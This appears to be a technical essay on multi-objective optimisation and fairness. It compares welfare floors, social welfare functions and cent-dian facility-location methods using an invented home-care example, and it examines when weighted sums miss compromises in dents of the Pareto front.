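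Their complaint is about limits on inequity, but it also applies to a welfare floor. The company would give up any amount of efficiency to reach the floor, but none to exceed it. With a floor of 56, it gives up 20 points of efficiency to run D, and it would still run D if D's efficiency were 1. With a floor of 55, it runs C, and it would still prefer C to a plan at (59, 89), which offers 34 more points of welfare for one point less of efficiency. A small error in the welfare survey could also decide whether C scores 55 or 54.9, and so whether the company switches to D.

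People who regard the minimum as an entitlement accept that no gain in efficiency can justify falling below it. If the company owes its clients a welfare of 50, then the money it saves by leaving them at 40 is money it should have spent on them. Plan B's efficiency of 90 doesn't count in its favour, because part of it comes from withholding what the clients are due. On this view, asking how much efficiency would justify a breach wrongly assumes that the entitlement can be traded for efficiency.

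Ramirez and colleagues defend an engineering version of this position. They argue that a solution that violates a non-negotiable requirement is inadmissible, however well it performs otherwise. Their best practical argument is that a stated floor makes accountability easier, because anyone can check whether a system meets it, and lowering it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty coefficient can have the same effect while looking like routine tuning. They give the example of a language model that should produce no unsafe responses but produces a few in return for being slightly more helpful, although nobody stated that trade. A client's family could hold the company to a welfare of 50 much more easily than to a multiplier of 1.

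This argument assumes that the requirement is non-negotiable. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences but do not say how to tell whether client welfare is a soft preference or a hard requirement. The defence is therefore most convincing when the floor comes from outside the table of plans, such as from a contract, a law or evidence about what neglect does to people. If the manager looks at the five plans and chooses a floor of 55 because 56 would cost too much, she has made a trade-off, and Chen and Hooker can fairly ask what principle she used.

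An entitlement also addresses only half of their objection, because it explains why the company may not go below 50 but gives no reason to ignore welfare above 50. A method by H. W. Corley, which Miettinen describes, can address the other half by combining floors with weights. The company would first discard every plan with welfare below 50, which leaves C, D and E, and then maximise a weighted sum. C wins if the weight on welfare is below 4/11, and D wins if it is higher. The exchange rate then applies only to what the clients receive above their minimum. With strictly positive weights, every winner is Pareto optimal, and the method can still reach any Pareto optimal plan if the company sets the floors at that plan's own values.

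Floors that no plan can meet are harder to defend. With a floor of 95, the method returns no plan, but the company still needs one for tomorrow's visits. Mavrotas and Florios report that Matthias Ehrgott and Stefan Ruzika criticised the method for this kind of inflexibility and proposed elastic constraints, which a plan may miss if it takes a penalty. With a floor of 95 and a penalty of 4 per missing point, the method selects D, which comes closest to the floor. The company would have to set the penalty high enough that breaching a floor is never the best option when some plan can meet it. Otherwise, the method could trade the entitlement away for gains elsewhere.

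A floor of 50 on clients' average welfare can still leave many clients below 50. If each client is entitled to a welfare of 50, the company needs a separate floor for each of them, and there may be no rota that satisfies every floor. The company then has to decide how to weigh one client's shortfall against another's.

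## Social welfare functions: choosing the formula on ethical grounds

A *social welfare function* scores a whole distribution of well-being. People who favour this approach first decide what the company owes to clients who are unequally well off, then look for a formula that expresses it. That decision determines which plans the formula can reach, so a plan it never selects may be one the company ought never to choose.

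*A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) surveys 19 fairness criteria, many of which an optimiser can maximise like any other objective. To apply the main ones to the five plans, let the first column of the table now measure the well-being of clients who live in town, and the second that of clients in outlying villages. The two groups are the same size, and both scores use the same scale. Plan A gives the town 100 and the villages 10, while plan C gives them 60 and 55.

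### What three principles settle

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, require three things of a fair formula:

- *Pareto principle*: a dominating outcome scores higher.
- *Impartiality*: swapping the groups' scores makes no difference.
- *Pigou–Dalton principle*: moving points from a better-off group to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as the transfer is smaller than the gap between them.

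These principles eliminate A. Moving 10 points from the town to the villages turns A's (100, 10) into (90, 20), an improvement under the Pigou–Dalton principle. Giving the villages another 20 points produces B, which is better still under the Pareto principle. They also eliminate E, because C dominates it. An impartial formula must score B and D equally, because each gives one group 90 and the other 40.

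Only the comparison between B (90, 40) and C (60, 55) remains open. The Pigou–Dalton principle does not settle it, because moving from B to C would take 30 points from the town and give the villages only 15. The main welfare functions differ in how they rank the two.

| Function | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 110 | 130 | 115 | 130 | 100 | B and D |
| Maximin | 10 | 40 | 55 | 40 | 50 | C |
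| Nash product | 1,000 | 3,600 | 3,300 | 3,600 | 2,500 | B and D |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 (× 1,000) | −110 | −36.1 | −34.8 | −36.1 | −40 | C |
| Gini, weight 0.7 on the worse-off | 37 | 55 | 56.5 | 55 | 50 | C |

### The sum, maximin and leximin

The *utilitarian sum* is u₁ + … + uₙ, where uᵢ is the well-being of person or group i. It is Harsanyi's weighted sum with the equal weights that impartiality requires. A point counts the same whoever has it, so C ranks below B because its total is 15 points lower. The sum satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle only in a weak form, because a transfer leaves the total unchanged.

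*Maximin* ranks outcomes by their lowest score, min(u₁, …, uₙ). Chen and Hooker trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people agreeing on the structure of society before they know their own place in it. He argued that a person could rationally accept being the worst off only if the worst-off person would have been even worse off under any other arrangement. Rawls meant this to apply to social institutions and to goods that every rational person wants, so using it to schedule home care extends his argument.

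Maximin ranks plans only by the score of the worst-off. *Leximin* maximises the lowest score first, then the second lowest among the plans that tie, and so on. The economist Peter Hammond gave it an axiomatic basis in the 1970s. His equity condition applies when a change affects only two people. If the worse-off person gains, the better-off person loses, and their order stays the same, the outcome is at least as good as before, however large the loss. Leximin is the only ranking that satisfies this condition, the Pareto principle and impartiality. The equity condition applies to the move from B to C because the villages gain, the town loses, and the town remains better off.

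The main objection to both rules is that they put the worst-off person first however large the loss to others. Suppose the company has 100 hours of care for ten clients. Nine of them gain a point of well-being per hour, and the tenth, who has an incurable illness, gains a tenth of a point. Maximin gives everyone about 5.3 points, which means giving the tenth client about 53 of the hours. If the other nine shared all the hours, they would have about 11 points each.

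Maximin gives an even stranger result if the tenth client is capped at 5 hours. That client then gets at most half a point, so giving everyone else half a point is optimal under maximin, even though it leaves 90.5 hours unused. Leximin would distribute those hours, but without a cap it results in as large a loss of total welfare as maximin.

### The Nash product

The *Nash product* multiplies the scores. It comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which two parties must agree or fall back on a default outcome d. The function is (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), and the table uses a default of zero for both groups.

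Nash derived the product from axioms. He required that the agreement be Pareto optimal, treat the parties symmetrically, stay the same when rejected options are removed, and not depend on the unit or zero point of either party's utility scale. Later theorists showed that certain bargaining procedures between rational parties lead to the same agreement.

Chen and Hooker object to the axiom about scales because judging fairness requires comparing people. If the company halved all the village scores, B would become (90, 20) and D (40, 45). Anyone who reads these as well-being on a common scale would find D far more equal than B, yet the two would still have equal products.

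The default is also a problem, because bargaining from an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair agreement. With a default of 35 for each group, C wins with 25 × 20 = 500, against 275 for B and D. If the default were 50 for the town and 0 for the villages, B would win with 1,600, against 550 for C. The villages would then lose 15 points because the default favoured the town.

### Alpha-fairness

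The *alpha-fair* functions connect the sum, the Nash product and maximin through one parameter:

W(u) = [u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)] / (1 − α) for α ≥ 0, α ≠ 1, and W(u) = log u₁ + … + log uₙ for α = 1.

At α = 0, this is the sum of the scores. At α = 1, it ranks outcomes the same way as the Nash product, and as α grows without limit, it approaches maximin. The economist Anthony Atkinson studied the family early on as a way to express aversion to inequality. A welfare function that applies one continuous transformation to every score and adds the results belongs to this family exactly when it meets three conditions: it satisfies the Pareto principle, it satisfies the weak Pigou–Dalton principle, and its ranking never changes when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number.

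The parameter α sets how gains to one group are weighed against losses to another. When group j is better off than group i, one more point for i offsets a loss of about (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α points by j. At B the town's score is 2.25 times the villages', so one more point for the villages offsets a loss to the town of 1 point at α = 0, 2.25 points at α = 1 and about 5 points at α = 2.

Moving from B to C takes two points from the town for each point the villages gain. At α = 1, the Nash product ranks C below B, even though this exchange seems acceptable at B. The acceptable rate falls as the gap closes, and at C it is only 1.09 town points per village point. Along the straight line from B to C, the product peaks at 3,612.5 a sixth of the way along, then drops to 3,300 at C. No plan exists at the peak, so the company has to make the whole move or none of it. C ranks above B once α exceeds about 1.54.

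Chen and Hooker object mainly that α has no meaning outside the formula, so nobody can say which value suits a given problem. They also point out that for α of 1 or more, an equal distribution can tie with an arbitrarily unequal one. At α = 1, for example, (60, 60) ties with (1, 3,600). This is less worrying for larger α. At α = 2, any plan that ties with (60, 60) must leave the worse-off group with more than 30, however much the other group gains, so the formula works much like a welfare floor.

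### The generalised Gini function

The *generalised Gini function* gives weights to positions instead of people. If u₍₁₎ is the lowest score, u₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on, it is

ω₁u₍₁₎ + ω₂u₍₂₎ + … + ωₙu₍ₙ₎, with ω₁ > ω₂ > … > ωₙ > 0.

It satisfies all three of Siddique and colleagues' principles, but so do the alpha-fair functions with α above 0. Unlike them, it is linear as long as nobody changes position. If the villages are worse off in two plans, adding the same points to both does not change the order of the plans, provided the villages are still worse off afterwards.

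With a weight of w on the worse-off group and 1 − w on the other, C scores 60 − 5w, while B and D each score 90 − 50w, so C wins when w is above 2/3. A fixed weight of 2/3 on the second score also made C equal to B, but D was then well ahead. Under D, the Gini function puts the larger weight on the town because the town is worse off there, so D loses its advantage.

For two groups, the Gini function is the lower of two weighted sums, one giving the larger weight to the town and the other to the villages. Siddique and colleagues state that, for functions of this kind, some weighted sum selects each fair solution. This is true if the attainable set is convex, because every Pareto optimal outcome is then supported. It is false when the choice is limited to the five individual plans, because the Gini function selects C and no weighted sum does.

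The weights remain hard to justify. Chen and Hooker note that a longer list of decreasing weights only gives the modeller more weights to justify. The problem also takes more work to solve, because it is not known in advance who will be worst off.

### How sharply the formula must curve

The functions that select C do so because their lines of equal score bend more than the dent does. On each function's line through C, the point where the town has 90 gives the well-being the villages would need for a plan to tie with C.

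| Function | Village score needed to tie with C |
|---|---|
| Sum | 25 |
| Nash product | 36.7 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | 42.1 |
| Gini, weight 0.7 | 42.1 |
| Maximin | 55 |

B gives the villages 40, so it beats C under the sum and the Nash product but loses under the other three formulas. The Nash product's line is curved, but not enough to select C, so replacing a weighted sum with a non-linear formula does not guarantee that points in a dent can be reached.

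The condition is easy to state for a smooth front. Suppose the front is the curve u₂ = h(u₁), and the line of equal score that touches it at some point is u₂ = g(u₁). The point can be the best one nearby only if the front does not rise above that line, which requires

h″ ≤ g″

at the point where they touch. In a dent, h″ is positive. A weighted sum has straight lines, so g″ is zero and the condition fails. For an alpha-fair function at a point where both groups have the score u, g″ equals 2α/u, so a larger α can reach a deeper dent.

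A good test is the quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0) that Ramirez and colleagues used to show the failure of fixed multipliers. At its midpoint, both scores are about 0.29 and h″ is about 2.83, so α must be at least 0.41 for the midpoint to beat nearby points. For it to beat the ends of the arc as well, α must exceed about 0.44. The Nash product has α = 1, so it reaches the middle of this dent even though it misses C.

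### The same choice on another scale

An alpha-fair function transforms each score and adds up the results. At α = 2, each score u becomes −1/u. If the company had recorded −1/u in the first place, the plain sum would select C. On the new plot, C would lie above the line from B to D, so the dent would be gone, as it was when the company rescored its questionnaire.

Two managers could therefore use the same calculation to choose C for different reasons. One thinks the scores measure well-being correctly but holds the moral view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The other wants to maximise total well-being but thinks that an extra point on the questionnaire improves a life less when the score is already high, a claim about the clients that evidence might support or undermine.

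If well-being has no natural unit, no evidence can decide between them, so whether C lies in a dent is arbitrary. This doesn't make the choice between B and C arbitrary, because the town still loses and the villages gain. A person can judge whether that is right without deciding how much of the judgement belongs in the scale and how much in the formula.

The functions differ in how much they require of the scale.

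| Function | Changes of scale that never alter its ranking |
|---|---|
| Sum | A common change of unit, and any shift of each group's zero point |
| Maximin and leximin | Any order-preserving change applied to both groups alike |
| Nash product, with the default fixed at zero | A separate change of unit for each group |
| Alpha-fairness, other α above 0 | A common change of unit |
| Generalised Gini | A common change of unit and a common shift of the zero point |

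Maximin's choice of C is therefore the most robust result, because it requires only that the company can tell which of two people is worse off, even if they are in different groups.

The zero point is a practical problem for the Nash product and alpha-fairness because both need positive scores. Scores on ASCOT, the care questionnaire, can be negative, so a modeller would have to shift them, and the size of the shift can change which option is selected. Subtracting the same number from every home-care score makes the Nash product select C once that number exceeds 20.

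Engineers transform objectives for a different reason, to reach more of the Pareto front. Timothy Athan and Panos Papalambros evaluated two such methods in *A note on weighted criteria methods for compromise solutions in multi-objective optimization* (1996). One is compromise programming, which raises each objective's shortfall to a power and moves from the weighted sum towards Chebyshev scalarisation as that power increases. The other uses exponentials of the objectives.

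The transformation has to be concave, like the rescalings in Neussel and Stein's result. Squaring is convex, and adding the squares of the two scores selects A, with 10,100 against 9,700 for B and D and 6,625 for C.

An exponential version minimises v₁e^(−ku₁) + … + vₘe^(−kuₘ), where the v's are positive weights and k controls the curvature. With equal weights, C wins once k exceeds about 0.026. With suitable weights and a large enough k, the method can reach any Pareto optimal plan on a finite list. For a plan with scores u₁*, …, uₘ*, the weights vᵢ = e^(kuᵢ*) work because they make each of its terms 1, so its sum is m. Any plan with different scores is worse on some objective by some amount δ, so one of its terms is e^(kδ). For large k, that term alone exceeds m.

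This guarantee depends on adjusting the weights to suit the plan. An engineer can do that freely when the objectives are cost and mass. But when the objectives are the well-being of two groups of people, unequal weights violate impartiality and can also lead the method to select A.

### What fairness can cost in total well-being

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, offer a way to choose α by its possible consequences. They measure efficiency by the sum of everyone's utility and calculate how much of the highest possible sum an alpha-fair choice can lose. If n parties share a convex attainable set and each could reach the same maximum alone, the share lost is at most

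1 − min over x in [1, n] of (x^(1+1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x).

At α = 1 the bound simplifies to 1 − (2√n − 1)/n, which is 25% for four parties and 81% for a hundred. In general, the guaranteed share of the total shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)) as the number of parties grows. These worst cases are realistic. Bertsimas and colleagues constructed examples, such as data flows sharing a network, whose losses came within 2.3 percentage points of the bound.

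A second bound limits the opposite loss, how far the worst-off party can fall below what maximin would have given it. The guaranteed share shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/α), so a larger α gives more protection. With four parties, the two bounds are as follows.

| α | Largest loss of total utility | Largest loss to the worst-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| Maximin | 36% | 0% |

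Bertsimas and colleagues suggest α = 2 for a manager who wants to balance the losses. They think that a manager with four parties should consider only values between about 0.5 and 2, or else use the sum or maximin. For a manager who will accept a 20% loss of total utility, they read an α of about 1 off their graph, but their formula gives a 25% loss at that value. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 20% requires an α of about 0.6.

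They tested the approach on historical air traffic data for four airlines with about 4,000 flights a day between 54 airports. In bad weather, the US aviation authority has to distribute delays among airlines. Minimising total delay reduced it by roughly 10% compared with the existing rule, but some airlines gained nothing. Maximin gave all four airlines nearly the same reduction. The alpha-fair schedules saved less time in total than the delay-minimising one, though the difference was relatively small.

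The bounds do not apply to a list of plans with a dent. Suppose the company multiplies the village scores by 10/9, so that each group's best score is 100. At α = 2, C still ranks first, but its total is 121.1, which is 13.5% below D's 140. The bound for two parties is just under 10%. Someone who set α by the formula would therefore lose more total well-being than the formula appears to allow, because no plan between B and D is nearly as fair as C with a smaller loss.

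### Priority for people near the bottom

Chen and Hooker prefer a parameter in the same units as well-being. They build on a function from *Combining equity and utilitarianism in a mathematical programming model*, a 2012 paper by John Hooker and H. P. Williams. For two groups, that function is

W(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂ if |u₁ − u₂| ≥ Δ, and 2 min(u₁, u₂) + Δ otherwise.

With more people, the function counts anyone within Δ of the worst-off as disadvantaged and treats them as if they had the lowest score. It adds everyone else's well-being. At Δ = 0 this is the sum, and for large Δ it is maximin. Among the five plans, C wins once Δ exceeds 20. B has a gap of 50, so the fairness rule does not apply to it until Δ exceeds 50. Until then, B scores its full total of 130, while C scores 110 + Δ.

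A wide gap turns the fairness rule off, on the view that equality by then requires too large a sacrifice in total welfare. Chen and Hooker's survey also describes the reverse design, which uses the sum while the gap is small and switches to maximin when inequality becomes too great. In that version C wins when Δ is *below* 35, and a person already more than Δ above the lowest score has no claim to more. The two designs reflect opposite views about inequality, so a company has to know which one its software uses before it sets Δ.

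The Hooker–Williams function has a more serious flaw. With Δ = 3 and the worst-off person at 0, anyone else's score can change within the range 0 to 3 without affecting the function's value. Chen and Hooker (2021) point out in *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model* that this matters most when little can be done for the worst-off person. Once that person has received all the help possible, the function ignores the other disadvantaged people.

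Their solution replaces maximin with leximin and works in steps. The optimiser first maximises the Hooker–Williams function and fixes the lowest score it finds. It then maximises a second function to find the next lowest score, and so on. As long as the k-th lowest score is within Δ of the lowest, the function for step k is

nu₍₁₎ + (n − 1)u₍₂₎ + … + (n − k + 1)u₍ₖ₎ + the sum of (uᵢ − u₍₁₎ − Δ) over everyone more than Δ above the lowest.

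Each disadvantaged person therefore receives priority in turn, with gradually less weight. When the next lowest score is more than Δ above the lowest, the function becomes the plain sum, which determines the remaining scores. With three or more people, these functions can violate the Pigou–Dalton principle, but they satisfy a weaker version in which everyone above one level gives up an equal share and everyone below a lower level receives an equal share.

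*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* applies the method to a health budget. Patients who need pacemakers, hip replacements, heart surgery, transplants or kidney dialysis are divided into 33 groups, and the budget covers treatment for all members of a group or none. The scores are quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life adjusted for health. Chen and Hooker warn that the cost and clinical data are outdated, so the figures illustrate the method and are not advice on what to fund.

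| Δ in QALYs | Average QALYs per patient | Dialysis groups treated, of 12 | Pacemaker groups treated, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 7.544 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 7.514 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 to 1.9 | 7.226 | 10 | 3 |
| 3.4 to 4.55 | 7.091 | 12 | 2 |
| 11.6 to 13 | 6.802 | 12 | 1 |
| above 13 | 5.942 | 12 | 0 |

Maximising total QALYs leaves out every dialysis group, because dialysis is expensive for the years it adds. At a Δ of 1, ten of the twelve groups receive it, and the average falls by 4%. Under the original Hooker–Williams function, most dialysis patients receive it only when Δ exceeds 5. At the other extreme, pacemaker patients go untreated, even though pacemakers are fairly cheap, because these patients are better off without treatment than anyone else. The average is then 21% below its maximum. Adding a small reward for total QALYs to break ties raises that average to 6.309.

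A health authority could explain to patients that a Δ of 1 gives priority to people within one QALY of the worst-off, but it couldn't explain an α of 2 as plainly. However, knowing what Δ means isn't enough to predict how a given value will affect the average. Raising Δ from 5 to 5.1 increases the average from 6.940 to 7.091, while raising it past 13 abruptly lowers the average by 0.86. Such jumps are likely when treatments go to a whole group or to nobody, so the authority would have to solve the problem for many values of Δ before it could responsibly choose one.

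## Do unreachable compromises occur in real planning problems?

The home-care plans are invented, and C was deliberately placed in a dent in the front. A defender of weighted sums can agree that they cannot reach C and still argue that real fronts rarely have dents, or that the dents are too shallow to matter.

Facility location is a good place to test this reply, because it sets efficiency directly against the welfare of the worst-served. A planner has to choose a site for a clinic or a fire station. The *median* is the site with the shortest average distance to the clients, and it tends to favour people in towns. The *centre* is the site with the shortest maximum distance, so it favours whoever lives furthest out. (Shorter distances are better, so an outcome in a dent has longer distances than the straight line between its neighbours.)

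### Halpern's cent-dian

In papers of 1976 and 1978, J. Halpern proposed a compromise between the two sites, which he called the *cent-dian*. It minimises

H(x) = λG(x) + (1 − λ)F(x),

where G(x) is the longest distance from site x to any client, λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and F(x) is the total distance. Hansen, Labbé and Thisse (1991), in *From the median to the generalized center*, replaced the total with the average, which is closer in size to the maximum. Either way, the cent-dian minimises a weighted sum.

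Halpern had good reason to expect this to work. On a *tree*, a road network without loops, the cent-dians for all values of λ fill the path from the median to the centre. Hansen and colleagues state that this path is also the complete set of Pareto optimal sites. As a facility moves along a path in a tree, its distance from any client falls until it reaches the turning to that client, then rises. This distance is a convex function of the facility's position, and so are the average and maximum of several such distances, so the Pareto front has no dent.

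Even on a tree, the weight λ is awkward to use for choosing a site. Moving the facility a kilometre towards the centre shortens the longest distance by a kilometre and lengthens the average by at most a kilometre, so the centre is optimal for every λ from one half upwards. A site partway between two junctions is optimal at only one value of λ, where it ties with the whole stretch of road around it.

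The guarantee no longer holds when a network has loops, because distance is no longer convex. On a ring road, the distance between a client and a facility grows as the facility moves away, until it is halfway round, and then shrinks because the client can drive the other way. Hansen and colleagues note that on a general network the cent-dians include only sites on the outer hull of the attainable outcomes.

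### Ogryczak's missing site

Włodzimierz Ogryczak examined the consequences in *On cent-dians of general networks* (1997). *Conditional Median* (Ogryczak and Zawadzki, 2002) reproduces his example, in which two towns have 47 clients each, six other places have one client each, and the planner considers three sites.

| Site | Average distance | Longest distance | Average for the worst-served 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
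| a | 1.28 | 9 | 6.2 |
| b | 3.14 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| c | 4.88 | 5 | 5 |

Site a lies between the towns and c is the centre. Site b is never a cent-dian, although it looks like a natural compromise, because it does as well as a only when λ is at least 0.49 and as well as c only when λ is at most 0.45. As λ rises, the choice switches directly from a to c at about 0.47.

Ogryczak addressed this with a Chebyshev version of the cent-dian, which can identify every Pareto optimal compromise on any network. Ogryczak and Zawadzki later proposed the *conditional median*, which minimises the average distance for the worst-served clients, defined as a chosen share of all clients. With a share of 5%, it selects b.

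The 1997 paper also criticised the *generalised centre*, which Hansen and colleagues had introduced to reduce inequality by minimising the difference between the longest and the average distance. A site far from everybody can score well because all the distances are nearly equal. Hansen and colleagues saw the problem and excluded any site if another was closer to some clients and no farther from the rest.

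Whether the weighted sum misses a compromise also depends on which objectives it adds. Ogryczak (1998), in *Location Problems from the Multiple Criteria Perspective*, treats each client's distance as a separate objective. His example has two clients and three sites, with distances of (1, 10), (10, 1) and (6, 6). The clients live near two motorway exits, and the third site is halfway along a local road between them. No weights on the two clients select the halfway site, because at equal weights its total is 12 and the others' is 11, and unequal weights favour one of the other sites even more. Halpern's formula selects the halfway site whenever λ exceeds 1/9, because its average distance is only 0.5 longer than that of the other sites and its longest distance is 4 shorter.

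### Designing a whole network

*On λ-Cent-Dians and Generalized-Center for Network Design* (Bucarey, González-Blanco and colleagues, 2024) extends the question from one site to a set of links. A planner with a fixed budget decides which links to build. Each group of travellers uses the new network if it offers a route at least as short as its existing one. The objectives are the average and the longest journey.

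In one example, three networks are Pareto optimal. The most efficient has an average journey of 21.4 and a longest journey of 92, while the centre has an average of 65.2 and a longest journey of 70. The third network falls between them, with an average of 56.5 and a longest journey of 80, but no value of λ selects it.

Bucarey and colleagues prove that Ogryczak's Chebyshev remedy, which here minimises the larger of λG and (1 − λ)F, also works for whole networks. It selects the middle network when λ is between about 0.38 and 0.45. They report a much narrower range, 0.4467 to 0.4491, which would make the setting very hard to find. But at a λ of 0.40, for example, the middle network already has the lowest score, at 33.9, against 36.8 for the most efficient network and 39.1 for the centre.

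They also claim that this cannot happen on a tree, where they say only the most efficient network and the centre are Pareto optimal. Their proof assumes that the same travellers have the longest journey in every network, which need not be true. Suppose a council can link a hospital to two of three villages. Without a link, the journey takes 100 minutes for 1,000 people from North, 90 minutes for 2,000 people from East, and 80 minutes for 3,000 people from West. A link cuts the journey from a village to 10 minutes.

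| Villages linked | Average journey | Longest journey |
|---|---|---|
| East and West | 25 | 100 |
| North and West | 36.7 | 90 |
| North and East | 45 | 80 |

The possible links form a star, which is a tree, and all three plans are Pareto optimal. No weights select the North and West plan, because its average would have to be 35 or less for it to lie on or below the line between the other two. Halpern's result for a single facility therefore does not extend to networks.

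### How deep the dents are

One can measure the depth of a dent in the Pareto front by holding one objective fixed and finding the gap in the other between the missed outcome and the line joining its neighbours. Dividing this gap by the difference between the neighbours in that same objective gives a share that does not depend on units.

| Missed outcome | Gap to the line | Difference between neighbours | Depth |
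|---|---|---|---|
| Ogryczak's site b | 0.15 | 3.6 | 4% |
| Links to North and West | 1.7 | 20 | 8% |
| Bucarey and colleagues' middle network | 11.2 | 43.8 | 26% |
| Plan C | 15 | 50 | 30% |

Even a shallow dent, like the first two, can keep a planner far from the compromise she wants. Site b is only 0.15 from the line between its neighbours, but a planner who uses a weighted sum has to accept a or c instead. Site a raises the longest distance from 7.1 to 9, and site c raises the average from 3.14 to 4.88. The width of the gap between the neighbours therefore matters as much as the depth of the dent. A shallow dent is easier to repair, though, because the formula needs less curvature.

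A deep dent can also indicate that the missed outcome is a poor trade-off. In Bucarey and colleagues' example, moving from the most efficient network to the middle one lengthens the average journey by 35.1 and shortens the longest by 12. Moving on to the centre lengthens the average by only another 8.7 and shortens the longest by a further 10. A planner who accepts the first step would usually want the second as well. She has reason to stop at the middle network only if she considers a longest journey of 80 good enough and further reductions much less important, which is how the home-care manager regards a welfare of 55 and further gains.

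All four cases are constructed, so they show that dents can occur but say nothing about how often they do.

### How often the weights find a compromise

Ogryczak and Zawadzki provide some evidence on how often compromises are unreachable. They used 30 tables of distances, 25 of them random and five from a public library of test problems, with 25, 50 or 100 clients. For each table they located one, two or three facilities, using 12 values of λ for the cent-dian and 12 shares for the conditional median, and counted the different solutions. The counts below are averages and include the median and the centre, so a count of 2 means the method found no compromise.

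| Clients | Cent-dian, one facility | Cent-dian, three facilities | Conditional median, one facility | Conditional median, three facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 6.2 |

With one facility and 25 or 50 clients, the ten intermediate weights produced no compromise on any of the 20 tables. Over the whole experiment, the cent-dian found more than one compromise in only 5% of cases.

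This is discouraging for anyone who expects to explore the options by varying a weight, but it does not show how many outcomes are unsupported. Some of the conditional median's extra solutions may be dominated on average and longest distance, because the method optimises neither. Twelve weights can also miss a supported outcome that is optimal only for a narrow range of weights. Where both methods find few solutions, as with one facility and 50 clients, there may be few compromises to find.

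The same doubt applies to a test by Bucarey and colleagues on a random network with 20 nodes. Weights of 0 and 0.25 produced one network, and weights of 0.5 and 0.75 produced another. The second network reduced the longest journey from 100 to 96 but raised the average from 45.0 to 47.1. The two networks differ so little that missing a compromise between them could hardly have mattered.

Planners also have a practical reason to keep using the weighted sum. In a companion paper on algorithms, Bucarey, González-Blanco and colleagues explain that once the links are fixed, the weighted problem splits into a separate routing problem for each group of travellers. They use this split to solve larger instances and report that their method is competitive with existing ones.

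### Beams and trusses

Dents take a different form in engineering. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (De Weer and Deckers, 2026) studies a beam fixed at one end and loaded at the other. An algorithm places the material, with the objectives of using little of it and keeping the beam stiff.

The program enforces a minimum width for bars and holes, as a manufacturer might. A hole therefore cannot shrink gradually to nothing, and a design with one hole cannot turn smoothly into a design with two. De Weer and Deckers traced a separate curve of best designs for each layout. Apart from some irregularities, each curve was free of dents. The overall front follows whichever curve is best at each point and has a dent wherever it switches curves.

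In their first example, a three-bar truss beats a two-bar truss over a wide middle range, but it saves less than 5% of the volume. This small saving also limits how non-convex the combined front can be. The two-bar curve is convex, and so is a copy of it with 5% less volume. The combined front lies between these two curves, so no point on it can be more than 5% of the two-bar volume away from the boundary of its convex hull. For very light, flexible beams, where a single bar overtakes the two-bar truss, the curves cross at sharper angles and the front is more strongly non-convex.

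These fronts are approximate because the program finds designs that are better than their close neighbours but may not be the best overall. The same limitation can help users of weighted sums. De Weer and Deckers point out that a weighted sum can find designs inside a dent if the solver stops at a local optimum. An engineer who starts from a three-bar truss may keep that layout at weights for which the true optimum is a two-bar truss. If she finds that weights work well enough, that would be partly because the solver missed the true optimum.

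### What produces a dent

Indivisible choices alone do not put a compromise out of reach of weighted sums, although critics of the method often blame them. Ogryczak, for example, attributes the missed halfway site to the discrete set of locations. But if the company could choose only from ten points on the arc of the rounded square, every one would still be supported, because each would lie on the outer hull. A discrete problem has a dent only when a middle option is worse than a weighted average of the options on either side of it.

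One reason for this is a switch between separate options. Each beam layout performs well over its own range, and results are worst near the changeover, where neither layout is at its best. The ring road is similar because clients switch from one route to the other.

Thresholds have the same effect. In Bucarey and colleagues' model, a partly built road to a remote village doesn't help anyone there. The longest journey gets shorter only once the village has a complete route that is better than the old one. Until then, money spent on the road lengthens other people's journeys without helping the people who are worst off.

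Fixed costs can produce a very wide dent. Suppose the home-care company starts at an efficiency of 100 and a client welfare of 10. Adding time to visits gains one point of welfare for each point of efficiency given up. Setting up a night team instead uses 20 points of efficiency before it helps anyone, then gains three points of welfare for each further point. If the company gives up 50 points of efficiency, the night team raises welfare to 100. If it gives up 30, either approach raises welfare to only 40, while the straight line between the two ends is at 64. Every outcome between the ends is in the dent, so a weighted sum selects either no improvement in welfare or the largest one.

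### Many small choices

The number of missed outcomes can grow while the dents in the front become less important. In a *knapsack problem*, a planner chooses items that fit within a budget. Suppose the company can afford two of five improvements, which add (9, 1), (7, 2), (5, 5), (2, 7) and (1, 9) to efficiency and welfare. Nine of the ten possible pairs are Pareto optimal, and four of those are unsupported: (12, 7), (11, 8), (8, 11) and (7, 12). If the company could afford only one improvement, five outcomes would be Pareto optimal and two of them unsupported. In both cases, each unsupported outcome totals one point less than the supported outcomes on either side of it, but the front is longer with two improvements, so a one-point shortfall matters less.

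Suppose instead that the company serves ten districts of equal size, each of which can run plan B, C or D, and averages their scores. This gives 21 Pareto optimal outcomes. The 11 that use only B and D are supported, and the ten that use C in exactly one district are not. Almost half of the front is therefore unsupported, but each unsupported outcome is only 1.5 points of welfare below the line, compared with 15 with a single district. Its nearest supported neighbours differ by 5 points on each objective instead of 50.

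Identical districts would all switch from B to D at the same weight, so the weighted sum would reach the outcomes in between only as ties. Real districts differ, so each would switch at a different weight. A manager who raised the weight on welfare would then move through the front in fairly small steps and might never notice the outcomes she had missed. The case for weighted sums is therefore strong when a plan consists of many separate decisions and both objectives are totals or averages.

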